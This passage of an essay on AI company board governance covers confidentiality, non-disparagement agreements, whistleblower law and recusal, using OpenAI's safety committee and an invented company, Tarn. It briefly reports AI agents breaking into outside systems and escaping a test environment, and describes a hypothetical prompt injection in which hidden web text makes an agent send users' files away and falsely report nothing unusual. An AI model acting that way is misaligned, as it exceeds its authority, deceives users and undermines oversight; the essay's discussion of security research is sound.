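Confidentiality can help a board oversee safety. A director who suspects that a model is dangerous may at first have only weak evidence. If she expects the press to report her concern, she may wait to raise it until she is sure, and the model may be in use by then. Managers are also more likely to bring the board bad news if they expect it to stay confidential.

This is a good reason to keep the discussion private, but a weaker reason to hide the result. The US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee publishes its decisions with each member's vote, releases minutes three weeks later and holds back full transcripts for about five years. Its members know about the delay in advance and can still argue in private. An AI company's safety committee could announce that it had delayed a model without naming the members who had been worried.

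Security is a better reason for hiding details. If the SSC announced that it was waiting for engineers to close a particular gap in a model's safeguards, attackers would know what to try on OpenAI's existing models. A general statement carries much less risk. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it would slow the development of a model called Astra because it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The public learned something important from that statement, which would not have helped anyone attack a computer.

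Legal privilege also lets directors seek candid advice about dangerous products. OpenAI, for example, faces a lawsuit from parents whose teenage son killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Its directors need to be able to ask lawyers whether a feature is dangerous enough to make the company liable. If one of them published the answer, opponents in court would try to use it, and the board might stop asking such questions in writing, which would be bad for safety as well as for OpenAI.

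### Kolter's public silence

Kolter knows a great deal that the public does not. OpenAI's leaders brief his committee on the safety evaluations of major models, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*. In November 2025 he told an interviewer that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* that he declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

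Kolter was much more open about risks in general. He discussed AI agents that might leak data after reading malicious text, the security of model weights, AI help with designing bioweapons, and the effects of chatbots on mental health. A professor with no board seat could have said all of this. Only Kolter and his colleagues could have told the public whether the committee had used its powers.

Six months later he answered that question in court, testifying in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. According to Robertson and colleagues, he also said that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, and that other teams had taken over some of the research of two safety teams whose closure had been controversial. His answer about the delays does not seem to have damaged OpenAI, which suggests the number of requests did not need to stay secret for long.

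His refusal in November may still have been sensible. If the chair of a safety committee says "no" whenever that is true, people will take his first refusal to answer as a yes, so he can protect a real secret only by also refusing when there is nothing to hide. A board could avoid this problem by publishing the number of delays at fixed intervals, even when there were none.

Kolter's silence in 2026 is harder to explain by confidentiality alone. By September, OpenAI had disclosed several incidents in which its AI agents had got into outside computer systems. *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a TechCrunch article republished by the Jordanian site Ammon News, reported that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents and that OpenAI had not answered a request for his view. He does not appear to have commented since.

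Other people at OpenAI have explained its safety decisions. On 28 September the company delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributed the decision to worries among OpenAI's researchers and did not mention the SSC. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Kolter's committee asked for the delay, approved it or only heard about it.

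Kolter could have commented on the published facts without revealing a secret. Christiano did so on the day he joined the same committee, writing that public evidence from the recent incidents suggested that AI agents undermining human control was "not just a theoretical possibility". He was only just joining, so nobody could read his words as a hint about what he had heard in a meeting. But Kolter had chaired the committee for about two years, so even a careful remark from him might have looked like a verdict on OpenAI, at a time when California's attorney general was taking an interest in the company's safety record.

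It would also be unfair to conclude that Kolter did nothing, since he may have pressed OpenAI's managers hard in private. Christiano seems to have anticipated the difficulty of judging such work from outside. In his statement on joining, he wrote that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That is reasonable advice, but outsiders cannot verify many of the results of a safety committee's work.

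### What a director's silence tells the public

We can measure what the public loses with an invented example. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that a new Tarn model has a serious safety problem. Before Amsel joins Tarn's board, she studies its models as an independent professor. If a model has a serious problem, there is a 70% chance that she will notice it and speak up, and she never raises a false alarm.

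Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have a serious problem. Amsel would warn the public about 140 of these and say nothing about the other 60 or the 800 sound models. She would therefore stay silent about 860 models, 60 of which have a serious problem. So if she says nothing about a model, the chance that it has a serious problem falls from 20% to about 7%.

Now suppose that she joins the board and never comments on any of Tarn's 1,000 models. Since 200 of them still have a serious problem, the chance that a model she is silent about has one is 20%. The public learns less from her than it did before she joined, even though she now knows more about the models.

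Most directors probably fall in between. If Amsel would speak up about a fifth of the dangerous models, she would be silent on 160 of them and on the 800 sound ones, so a model she did not criticise would still have about a 17% chance of being dangerous. The result does not depend much on the assumption that she never raises a false alarm as an independent critic. If she wrongly criticised 5% of the sound models in that role, a model she did not criticise would still have only about a 7% chance of being dangerous, although roughly one in five of her warnings would be mistaken.

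The public is worst off if it does not notice that Amsel's position has changed. Someone who remembers her as an outspoken professor may assume she would have spoken up about a serious problem, and so put the chance of one at 7% when it is really 20%. Her reputation for independence would then make people more confident in Tarn than they should be, even though she had said nothing untrue.

Joining the board could still be the right choice. If her questions and votes reduced the number of dangerous models released from 200 to 50, that might do more good than 140 public warnings, which Tarn could ignore. But because she would have to stay silent, outsiders couldn't tell whether she had prevented 150 dangerous releases or none. The public heard about the two delays at OpenAI from Kolter's testimony in a lawsuit that OpenAI did not bring.

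## Non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, and disclosures the law protects

Ruth Amsel owes Tarn a duty of confidentiality from the day she joins its board, even if she signs nothing. Tarn can also ask her to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) or a non-disparagement clause. People often call both NDAs, but someone who has signed only an NDA can still use public facts to criticise the company. A non-disparagement clause forbids that criticism too.

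### What each restraint forbids

Suppose Tarn's agreement with its directors contains two promises. Amsel agrees to keep secret all non-public information she receives through the board, including how her colleagues voted, until three years after she leaves. She also agrees never to make a statement that could harm Tarn's reputation.

The non-disclosure promise would stop her from describing the board's argument on a podcast or telling a journalist about the February test, but it would not affect her post about the two dates on Tarn's website. The non-disparagement promise would forbid that post. It might also cover her newspaper article about the whole industry, if a court thought readers would take it as criticism of Tarn.

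| Restraint | What it covers | How long it lasts | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of confidentiality | Non-public information learned as a director | As long as the information stays confidential, including after the director leaves | A lawsuit for disloyalty, a court order, or exclusion from the board's discussions |
| NDA | The information the contract specifies | The period in the contract, which may have no end | Damages for the company's loss, or a court order |
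| Non-disparagement clause | Criticism, whatever its source | The period in the contract, which may be a lifetime | Damages, and any money or shares the contract makes conditional on silence |

An NDA often repeats what the law already requires of a director, but it makes a lawsuit simpler because the company only has to show that she signed the contract and broke it, not that she was disloyal. An NDA can also help a careful critic if it clearly defines what is secret, since the legal duty is vague about that.

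A non-disparagement clause is harder to justify for a sitting director. It could conflict with a charity director's duty to the charity's mission, so a court might refuse to enforce it against her, but she would have to risk speaking before she knew how a court would rule.

### Contracts for board observers

A company has a particular reason to want a contract with a board observer, because an observer does not owe it a director's duties. In *Obasi Investment v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals* (2019), a US federal appeals court held that two observers did not perform functions similar to a director's under a securities law, partly because they could not vote and shareholders could not remove them.

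The National Venture Capital Association, a trade body for investors in start-ups, publishes a model contract in which a board observer agrees to hold information "in confidence and trust" and to treat it as a fiduciary would. The company may keep the observer out of part of a meeting to protect legal privilege or trade secrets, or because of a conflict of interest. The observer thus takes on by contract roughly the duty of confidentiality that a director owes automatically, but does not get a director's right to see everything.

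Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano are observers at OpenAI Group PBC, so whether the company itself can require them to stay silent probably depends mostly on what they have signed. Even if they have signed nothing, they are not free to leak its secrets, because they owe loyalty to the OpenAI Foundation, and a leak that hurt the company could also hurt the Foundation.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the agreements that its present directors and observers have signed. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement of Christiano's appointment described his posts but did not mention confidentiality or non-disparagement terms. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of Kolter's silence about the 2026 incidents comes from his own judgement and how much, if any, from a contract. Publishing the terms would show this without revealing anything about a model.

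### OpenAI's departure agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement forbidding them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. She wrote that even acknowledging the agreement would violate it. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares or similar interests they had already earned. For many of them, this equity was probably worth millions of dollars.

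*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post from the following weeks, reproduced some of the wording. Employees promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". They also promised to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever", and accepted liability for all damages OpenAI might suffer if they broke the agreement. The post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed.

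Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, putting nearly $2 million of equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The company backed down after the press reported on the agreements. On 23 May 2024 it told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not. It released them from their non-disparagement terms "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", and said it would remove the terms from future exit papers, according to Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). A provision was mutual if OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee.

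Altman apologised and wrote that he "did not know this was happening". But Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that documents leaked to Vox showed he and other senior executives had signed papers giving the company this power over equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but that would be a weak defence for a chief executive.

One person who had left OpenAI before it had a for-profit arm commented on the *Canaries* post that the company's release email lifted the ban on criticism but not the promise of secrecy. The commenter could now criticise OpenAI but had to ask for permission to mention that a ban had ever existed. Others received a broader message, in which OpenAI said it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all.

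People who had signed also disagreed about how much the agreement restricted them. The post at first described a promise not to "interfere" with OpenAI's business relationships as a ban on anything that might reduce the company's value. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, replied that the promise was only meant to stop people from taking those relationships for themselves. Beth Barnes, who runs the AI evaluation group METR, assumed when she signed that the non-disparagement clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. She later took legal advice and concluded that the agreement was probably unenforceable.

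They may well be right about the law, but a threat can deter people from speaking even if nobody sues. Someone with most of their savings in OpenAI shares would need to be very confident in their lawyer's advice before testing the clause. The promise of secrecy made the problem worse, because readers could not know when a former employee's favourable or neutral comments came from someone who had promised not to criticise the company.

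Barnes also thought that ordinary confidentiality agreements did more to prevent criticism than the non-disparagement clause, because they cover anything an employee has seen inside the company. This is probably even truer of directors, who learn most of what they know about a company's safety decisions from confidential papers and meetings.

It is unclear whether OpenAI expected departing directors to sign a similar agreement. Holden Karnofsky, a former board member, said he had not signed one. The *Canaries* post raised the possibility that Helen Toner had signed one but offered no evidence, and she has since criticised OpenAI's leadership in public.

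### Christiano's agreement

The *Canaries* post also named Christiano, then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI. It argued that the public could hardly trust an official to evaluate AI developers if he had promised not to criticise one of them. Hilton replied that officials in such jobs usually avoid criticising individual companies anyway, so as not to seem partisan. But he accepted that a private incentive to stay quiet would matter if an official needed to speak, especially if nobody knew about the incentive.

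Christiano first addressed the matter publicly in September 2026, when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and was asked about it. He confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement when he left OpenAI in 2021. He said he had held no OpenAI equity when he joined the government and still held none. He also disagreed with critics about what the agreement meant legally and in practice.

Because he had no equity, OpenAI could not use its strongest means of pressure, the threat to take equity away. The agreement's clause on damages did not depend on equity, so OpenAI could in theory still have sued him until 2024, when it released former staff from the ban on criticism. That release should have covered him if his agreement was the standard one and the ban was not mutual.

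If an old agreement is still in force when a researcher becomes a director, the company has a legal claim against someone who is supposed to oversee it. The director could speak freely in the boardroom but might hesitate to speak outside it, and might still be restricted after resigning in protest. A board that appoints a former employee should therefore cancel any such clause in writing and say publicly that it has done so.

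Even an agreement that no longer applies affects how people interpret a director's earlier record. Christiano had promised not to disparage OpenAI during part of the time he was earning his reputation as an independent voice. This doesn't show that he held anything back, since he might have written the same things without the agreement. But readers needed to know about the agreement to judge what he did not say about OpenAI, and they didn't.

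Some AI safety researchers also asked whether Christiano, who had kept quiet about the agreement for five years, would expose wrongdoing as a director. The question is fair, but his silence is only weak evidence that he wouldn't. Keeping a promise of secrecy about one's own contract is different from concealing a danger to the public, and Barnes said she had wanted a reputation for keeping her word so that AI developers would trust her with confidential information. Christiano could have spoken up more easily after the release in May 2024, and it would have been better if he had done so before he was a candidate for the board.

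### Federal rules that protect any individual

A protected disclosure is a report, usually to an authority, for which the law protects the person who makes it from contract claims, such as a claim under an NDA, or from retaliation by the company. Directors are more likely to be protected from contract claims than from retaliation.

Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids anyone to "impede an individual" from communicating with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule, published in the eCFR as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, specifically mentions directors. If a director contacts the SEC, its staff may talk to her without the consent of the company's lawyers.

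In November 2021 a federal court in New York held that an online auction company for sports memorabilia had broken the rule, according to the law firm Proskauer. The company had signed agreements that barred its investors from talking to the SEC, and then tried to enforce them. The rule also protects whistleblowers who are not employees, according to an earlier comment by the law firm Kramer Levin, *SEC Whistleblower Protection Rule Not Restricted to Employee Whistleblowers*. The SEC has enforced the rule against unlisted companies too, according to ACC, an association of in-house lawyers, so a director of an unlisted AI developer can also rely on it.

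However, the rule covers only possible violations of securities law. If Tarn released a dangerous model and told investors the truth about it, Amsel would have nothing to report to the SEC. The company may also generally enforce confidentiality over its lawyers' advice. The rule restricts what Tarn can do to stop her from reporting, but it does not guarantee her seat on the board. The SEC's whistleblower programme lets people sue an employer who retaliates against them, but an outside director is usually not an employee of the company.

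The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also protects any "individual", which would include a director. People are immune from trade secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or a federal, state or local official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They are also immune if they disclose it in a court filing made under seal.

This immunity applies only to claims under trade secret law, so Tarn could still accuse Amsel of breaking her duty of confidentiality or her NDA. A judge would probably be reluctant to punish a report that Congress had chosen to protect, but the Act does not expressly rule it out. The immunity also does not cover disclosures to a journalist or a podcast audience, however serious the violation.

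### Laws written for employees

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) deals much more directly with safety. Developers of the most advanced models may not adopt or enforce a contract that prevents covered employees from reporting certain dangers, and may not retaliate against those who report them. To be protected, a report must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate, according to the text published by the legal database Counsel Stack.

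Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Kolter's work on the SSC fits those responsibilities well, but an outside director is not normally an employee. Altman, as chief executive, has a better claim to be an employee than Kolter or Christiano.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53 itself, but only covered employees who report a catastrophic risk that breaks no rule. Sayidali and colleagues put the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Early drafts would also have covered contractors, but late amendments narrowed the law, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower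 Protections*.

SB 53 treats directors mainly as recipients of reports. Every quarter, a large developer must give its officers and directors a summary of employees' internal reports, except for any officer or director whom a report accuses, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and covered employees who suffer retaliation can sue. At OpenAI the developer is presumably the PBC, so the law would not entitle Kolter or Christiano to these summaries. Kolter does, however, have a separate right to the safety information that the PBC's directors receive.

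The law was still in force in mid-November 2026, when Moses (2026) listed it among the state's current AI laws in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Moses also noted that a US Department of Justice task force was targeting California's AI legislation, so the law's future is uncertain.

A broader bill in the U.S. Senate, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would protect people who report a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who foresaw that an OpenAI model might break out of its test environment, as happened before the attack on Hugging Face. It is unclear whether present law would protect that employee for warning the government, but the bill probably would.

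The bill would do much less for a director. The people it protects "include" present and former employees and independent contractors, and it does not mention directors. A paid director could argue that she is a contractor, or that the word "include" leaves room for others. Even then, the bill forbids retaliation that affects the terms of someone's work, and its remedies include reinstatement and double back pay, which do not suit a director who has lost a board election. No contract could waive the bill's protections, but they cover reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company, not to the press.

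Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The National Whistleblower Center, a campaign group, was still urging Congress in September to pass the Act. In October, three members of the House introduced another bill, to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at workplaces that the Federal Trade Commission regulates (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026).

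Leaving directors out of these laws denies outside directors the protection employees have, although they can be vulnerable in much the same way. The argument for leaving them out is that a director can question the chief executive, demand documents and vote, while an engineer who reports a danger may have none of these powers and risks losing a job. But one outside director among eleven cannot make the board act, and the majority can decline to re-elect her.

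### A skipped safety test

Suppose Tarn has promised in its published safety framework to test every model for its ability to help with cyberattacks. It releases a new model in May and tells the public and its investors that it has completed all its tests. In June, Amsel reads in her board papers that the engineers skipped the cyberattack test to meet the release date. Tarn is an ordinary company based in California, and she is not its employee. She could lawfully tell the following people:

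1. Her fellow directors and the managers responsible for safety. This is part of her job, and she should ask the board to record her concern in its minutes.
2. Tarn's lawyers, as long as she remembers that they represent the company and not her.
3. Her own lawyer, in confidence, for advice about what to do. If she needs to reveal a trade secret in order to report a suspected violation, the Defend Trade Secrets Act gives her immunity from a trade secret claim.
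4. The SEC, because Tarn may have misled its investors. She should leave out any advice from Tarn's lawyers.
5. The California attorney general, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The law's protection for employees does not cover her, so she should report in confidence and send only what the office needs. Tarn would find it hard to persuade a judge that she was disloyal for reporting a suspected violation to the authority that enforces the law.

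Telling a member of Congress would be riskier, since the bill that would protect such reports is not law and would probably not cover her even if it passed. She could tell Tarn's shareholders that she disagreed with the board about safety, but not what she had read in the papers. None of these laws would protect her if she gave the papers to a journalist, a campaign group or her university colleagues, even if doing so led Tarn to run the test.

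Amsel would have fewer options if Tarn had never promised to run the test. Skipping it might then be legal and not mislead investors, however dangerous the model was. The SEC would have little to investigate, and the immunity for disclosing trade secrets would not apply without a suspected violation of law. She would depend mainly on persuading the other directors, who may have approved the release.

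## Recusal from board decisions and from related research

Recusal means stepping out of a decision or a piece of work because of a conflicting interest. An academic on a company's board may have to recuse herself from some board decisions because of her outside interests, and from some outside work because of her board seat. If Tarn is choosing a firm to test its models and Ruth Amsel owns part of one candidate, she should leave the board's decision because she might profit at Tarn's expense. Leaving also means she can't try to persuade her colleagues in that discussion. If a government agency asks her to help judge whether Tarn's models are safe, she should decline, because the public should not have to rely on an evaluator who owes loyalty to the company she is evaluating.

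### Delaware's rules for a director with a conflict

Section 144 of title 8 of the Delaware Code covers transactions between a company and its directors, or between the company and another organisation that a director helps run or has a financial interest in. Delaware rewrote the section in March 2025. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Delaware Creates More Corporate Clarity and Overhauls Rules Governing Conflicted Transactions* (2025), the old version left judges to decide directors' duties in such cases, while the new one gives boards a procedure that shields directors from liability.

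Under the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025), a court cannot undo such a transaction or award damages against a director because of the conflict if any one of these conditions holds:

1. Everyone on the board, or on the committee that decides, knows the important facts about the conflict and the transaction, and a majority of the directors without a conflict approve it in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board has a conflict, a committee of at least two directors without one must approve it.
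2. Shareholders without a conflict approve it in an informed and uncoerced vote.
3. The transaction is fair to the company and its shareholders.

Directors can have a conflict without a personal financial interest. Under the section, family, professional and employment relationships also count if they would reasonably be expected to impair a director's objectivity. If Tarn were considering a $5 million gift to Amsel's department, Amsel would probably have a conflict even though none of the money would go to her.

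The section does not require her to leave the room. Its protection can apply even if she helped to negotiate the transaction, attended the meeting and voted. If OpenAI's directors voted on the Cerebras contract, for example, Altman and D'Angelo could have stayed for the vote without losing this protection, provided that the other directors knew about their shares in Cerebras and enough of them approved.

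Careful boards go further and have the director describe her interest in writing before the meeting, after which the company stops sending her papers on the subject. At the meeting she answers any factual questions and leaves before the discussion starts. The others vote, and the minutes record what she disclosed, when she left and how each of them voted, so the board can prove what it did if somebody later sues. H2O's *DGCL § 144* (2026), a note in an online law casebook, describes the section as a safe harbour and not the only way to deal with a conflict, so a board that follows a different procedure has not necessarily done anything wrong.

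The section fits contracts much better than safety decisions. A vote on whether to release a model is not usually a transaction with a director, so the general duty of loyalty applies instead, which has no checklist. An academic whose research bears on the vote has to judge with her colleagues whether her interest is large enough to matter.

A board can also end a recurring conflict by changing who sits on a committee. Altman was a member of OpenAI's safety committee, the SSC, when Zico Kolter joined it in August 2024. He had left by mid-September, probably because of concern about conflicts of interest, according to Fortune (2024). His departure was sensible because a chief executive has an interest in almost every release, and recusing himself each time would have excluded him from most of the committee's work.

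### Christiano's recusal from government work

When Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, he was a senior technical adviser at CAISI, the government body that evaluates AI models. In a footnote to its announcement, the Foundation wrote that "as a Senior Technical Advisor" he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI "as well as all model evaluations". That wording applies the recusal to his government work, and the Foundation announced no limit on his work as a director.

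He may have had little choice about recusing himself from OpenAI matters, because US law makes it a crime for federal employees to take part in particular government matters that affect the finances of an organisation they serve as a director. His promise about evaluations goes further and also covers models from Anthropic, Google and every other developer. There are good reasons for the wider promise, since an official who finds a fault in Anthropic's model may help OpenAI, and evaluators can see secrets that OpenAI's competitors have shared with the government in confidence.

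Under these terms, the government loses Christiano's expertise in testing models, though his colleagues there can still consult him about research. The U.S. Department of Commerce named him head of AI safety at its AI Safety Institute in 2024, and Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports that he designed and ran tests of leading companies' models. The terms are less clear about safety standards. A standard for protecting model weights would affect OpenAI along with everyone else, and the Foundation did not explain whether that would make it an OpenAI matter.

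Suppose CAISI found that a new OpenAI model could help attackers, and the SSC had to decide whether to delay it. Christiano could not have worked on the test, but his published terms would not stop him from considering the result and voting on it as a director. This seems right, since he holds no OpenAI equity and the Foundation appointed him partly for his experience of evaluating models. A more awkward problem is that he may remember confidential facts about competitors' models from his earlier government work, which recusal from future evaluations does not address. He would have to keep those facts from OpenAI's board even if they would help it judge a risk.

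Christiano had handled an earlier conflict more simply, by leaving Anthropic's oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, when he joined the government in 2024, according to Financial News. Recusal would have worked badly then, because a head of AI safety needs to be able to deal with Anthropic, one of the most important developers. An adviser can more easily do without model evaluations.

Sources differ on where Christiano now works in government. Financial News wrote that he had left CAISI but still advised a safety office in the Department of Commerce, whereas the Foundation placed his advisory post at CAISI itself. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three unnamed senior CAISSI officials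 to the White House. Nobody appears to have reported that Christiano was one of them or that his post has otherwise changed. If he did move, he would probably need new terms, since an adviser to the White House on AI can hardly avoid matters that affect OpenAI.

### Kolter's research and Gray Swan

Much of Kolter's safety research is about attacking language models. In 2023 his team automated the search for text strings that make a model ignore its safeguards when a user adds them to a forbidden request. Gray Swan, the security company he co-founded and advises, runs public contests in which people try to make AI models misbehave.

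OpenAI helps pay for some of these contests. Kolter co-wrote *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes a contest in spring 2025 where almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. The contest's sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the developer Reflection, lists OpenAI among Gray Swan's partners in a later series of contests that ran from late 2025 to August 2026.

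Kolter therefore chairs the committee that oversees OpenAI's safety while advising a business that works with OpenAI. If the board voted on a payment to Gray Swan, he should recuse himself, but managers probably approve such payments without asking the board. A less obvious conflict arises when the SSC considers whether OpenAI should do more testing before a release, because Gray Swan sells testing. The committee might also rely on Gray Swan's results, and Kolter would then be judging his own company's work. None of this shows that he has acted improperly, and a chair who leans towards more testing may be good for safety. But it would help the public to know which decisions he recuses himself from.

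No such terms appear to be public. OpenAI named Kolter's posts at Gray Swan and Bosch when it appointed him, but did not explain how the board would handle them. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon’s Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee* reports the appointment and the committee's role, but neither the university nor Kolter seems to have published how the university manages the conflict. Delaware's 2025 Act lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect directors' independence questionnaires, but the OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders. A footnote as short as Christiano's would give the public most of the information it needs.

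Another remedy is to give up the business interest. Dan Hendrycks, who co-founded Gray Swan with Kolter and others, chose to divest from it in 2024.

### The board seat in Kolter's papers

Since joining the board, Kolter has continued to publish research on weaknesses in models from OpenAI and its competitors. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which lists Kolter as one of its two senior authors, compared 13 models from nine developers in a competition. Contestants hid instructions in emails, files and web pages to make an AI agent do something harmful without telling its user.

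The author list gives Kolter's affiliation as Gray Swan AI. It also includes three OpenAI employees and staff from Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes. A separate note describes each organisation's contribution. Neither that note nor the main text mentions that Kolter is a director of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The main text of the 2025 paper names OpenAI as a sponsor but does not mention his board seat either.

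These are only two papers, and Kolter may disclose his board seat in others. He isn't hiding it, since his Datadog conference biography, *Zico Kolter*, lists it beside his role at Gray Swan. The results don't suggest favouritism, because the model that resisted attacks best was Anthropic's. Still, readers who see OpenAI employees on the author list will not guess that one of the senior authors helps to govern OpenAI, and one sentence would have been enough to tell them.

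Dziemian and colleagues gave each developer in the contest the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones, but not those on its competitors' private models. This stops OpenAI, for example, from learning how to break Anthropic's models. But Kolter is on OpenAI's board and also advises Gray Swan, which holds all the attacks. It is not public whether he can see the attacks on other developers' private models. If he can, he needs to keep them from OpenAI.

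### The same flaw in two companies' models

Suppose two of Amsel's doctoral students discover a flaw in Tarn's AI agent on 1 April. Hidden text on a web page can make the agent send a user's files to a stranger and then report that nothing unusual happened. On 15 April they find the same flaw in an agent from Ostrey, Tarn's main competitor. Amsel sits on Tarn's safety committee, which will vote on 10 May on whether to release the company's next model.

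If Amsel helped to design the study, she should be an author, because leaving her name off would hide her part in it. To stay off the paper without hiding anything, she would have had to hand supervision to a colleague before the students started on Tarn's model. It would also be better for her to sign both the paper about Tarn and the one about Ostrey, or neither. Stepping back from the first and signing the second might each look reasonable alone, but together they would mean that she put her name only to the flaws of her company's competitor.

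If she signs, the paper should state that she is a Tarn director. Even if she doesn't, the students should mention that their supervisor is one. She influences their funding and references, so readers may wonder how free they felt to criticise Tarn.

The students should tell each company about its own flaw. Amsel should make sure Tarn hears about its flaw quickly, since a loyal director would not leave its customers in danger, and she ought to warn her students in advance that she cannot keep such findings from the company. But she should not tell Tarn about Ostrey's flaw, because her students shared it so that Ostrey could repair it, not to help Tarn win customers. Somebody might object that a director owes her company useful news about a competitor, but she could have avoided this conflict by leaving the project before she learned of the flaw.

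Security researchers often give a company about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. If the students report Tarn's flaw on 2 April and Ostrey's on 16 April, the 90 days end on 1 July and 15 July. Publishing the details of Tarn's flaw on 1 July would show attackers how to exploit Ostrey's, so the students should hold both until 15 July. If Tarn asks for another month because it is about to sell shares, they should decide with a different supervisor, because they would find it hard to refuse a request from Amsel.

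On 10 May Tarn still hasn't repaired its flaw. Before the committee votes on the release, Amsel should tell the other members that her students found the flaw and plan to publish it. A delay might bring their paper more attention, but this gives her only a slight interest in the outcome, so she can probably stay and vote. She should leave if the committee is deciding whether to pay the students a reward or whether to fund her laboratory.

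Ostrey's serious flaw could cause more difficulty if Tarn's managers wanted to release the model early to win customers from Ostrey. Amsel knows that Ostrey will soon have to admit to the flaw, but she can't tell her colleagues, so they can't make an informed decision about her conflict. She should therefore recuse herself, saying only that she has a conflict. Even that may reveal something, because they know what her students work on.

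### What recusal leaves out

Recusal works best for a single decision, such as a contract, that the rest of the board can make without the conflicted director. But much of a director's influence comes before the vote. A committee's chair can affect which risks it discusses and which tests it asks managers to run, so recusal from the vote alone may make little difference.

A broader rule would prevent more of this influence but would also lose more of the director's knowledge. Suppose Tarn's safety committee makes 20 decisions in a year. One is about a contract with a testing company that Amsel owns, five others rely on that company's results, and all 20 depend partly on how easily an attacker could misuse a model, which is her research subject. If she recuses herself only from the contract decision, she misses one. If she also recuses herself from decisions that rely on her company's results,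 she misses six. If she recuses herself from every decision related to her research, she misses all 20.

When Kolter became chair of OpenAI's SSC in September 2024, the other members were a technology executive, a retired general and a lawyer. A rule that made him leave whenever model testing came up would have removed the committee's specialist just when it needed one. The committee could instead let him stay but ask another company for a second opinion whenever Gray Swan's results are important to a decision.

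Recusal is even less useful for public commentary, because there is no vote to leave. Amsel's colleagues can make a board decision without her, but nobody else can supply the criticism she would have made in a public debate about Tarn. Kolter's silence about the incidents of 2026 therefore did not resolve a conflict as leaving a vote can. Christiano's recusal terms neither restricted nor protected the warnings he published when he joined the board. A director who writes an article can disclose her seat, which lets readers allow for her loyalty to the company, but they still won't know what she left out.

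## Speaking as a private citizen while holding a board seat

A director is still a board member when she gives a lecture, and she can't recuse herself from that role as she can from a vote. The usual compromise is to speak in a personal capacity, meaning for herself and not for the board or the organisation. Paul Christiano did this in November 2026, about two months after joining the OpenAI Foundation's board, when he warned on a podcast that AI might take over within a year.

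### What a disclaimer changes in law

Suppose Ruth Amsel starts a radio interview by saying that she speaks only for herself. Listeners then know that Tarn has not approved her words and that they should not treat them as its policy. If she says she would like the next model to come out later, a customer cannot reasonably complain that Tarn promised a delay. The disclaimer may also help show her good faith, since she did not use Tarn's authority to make her point.

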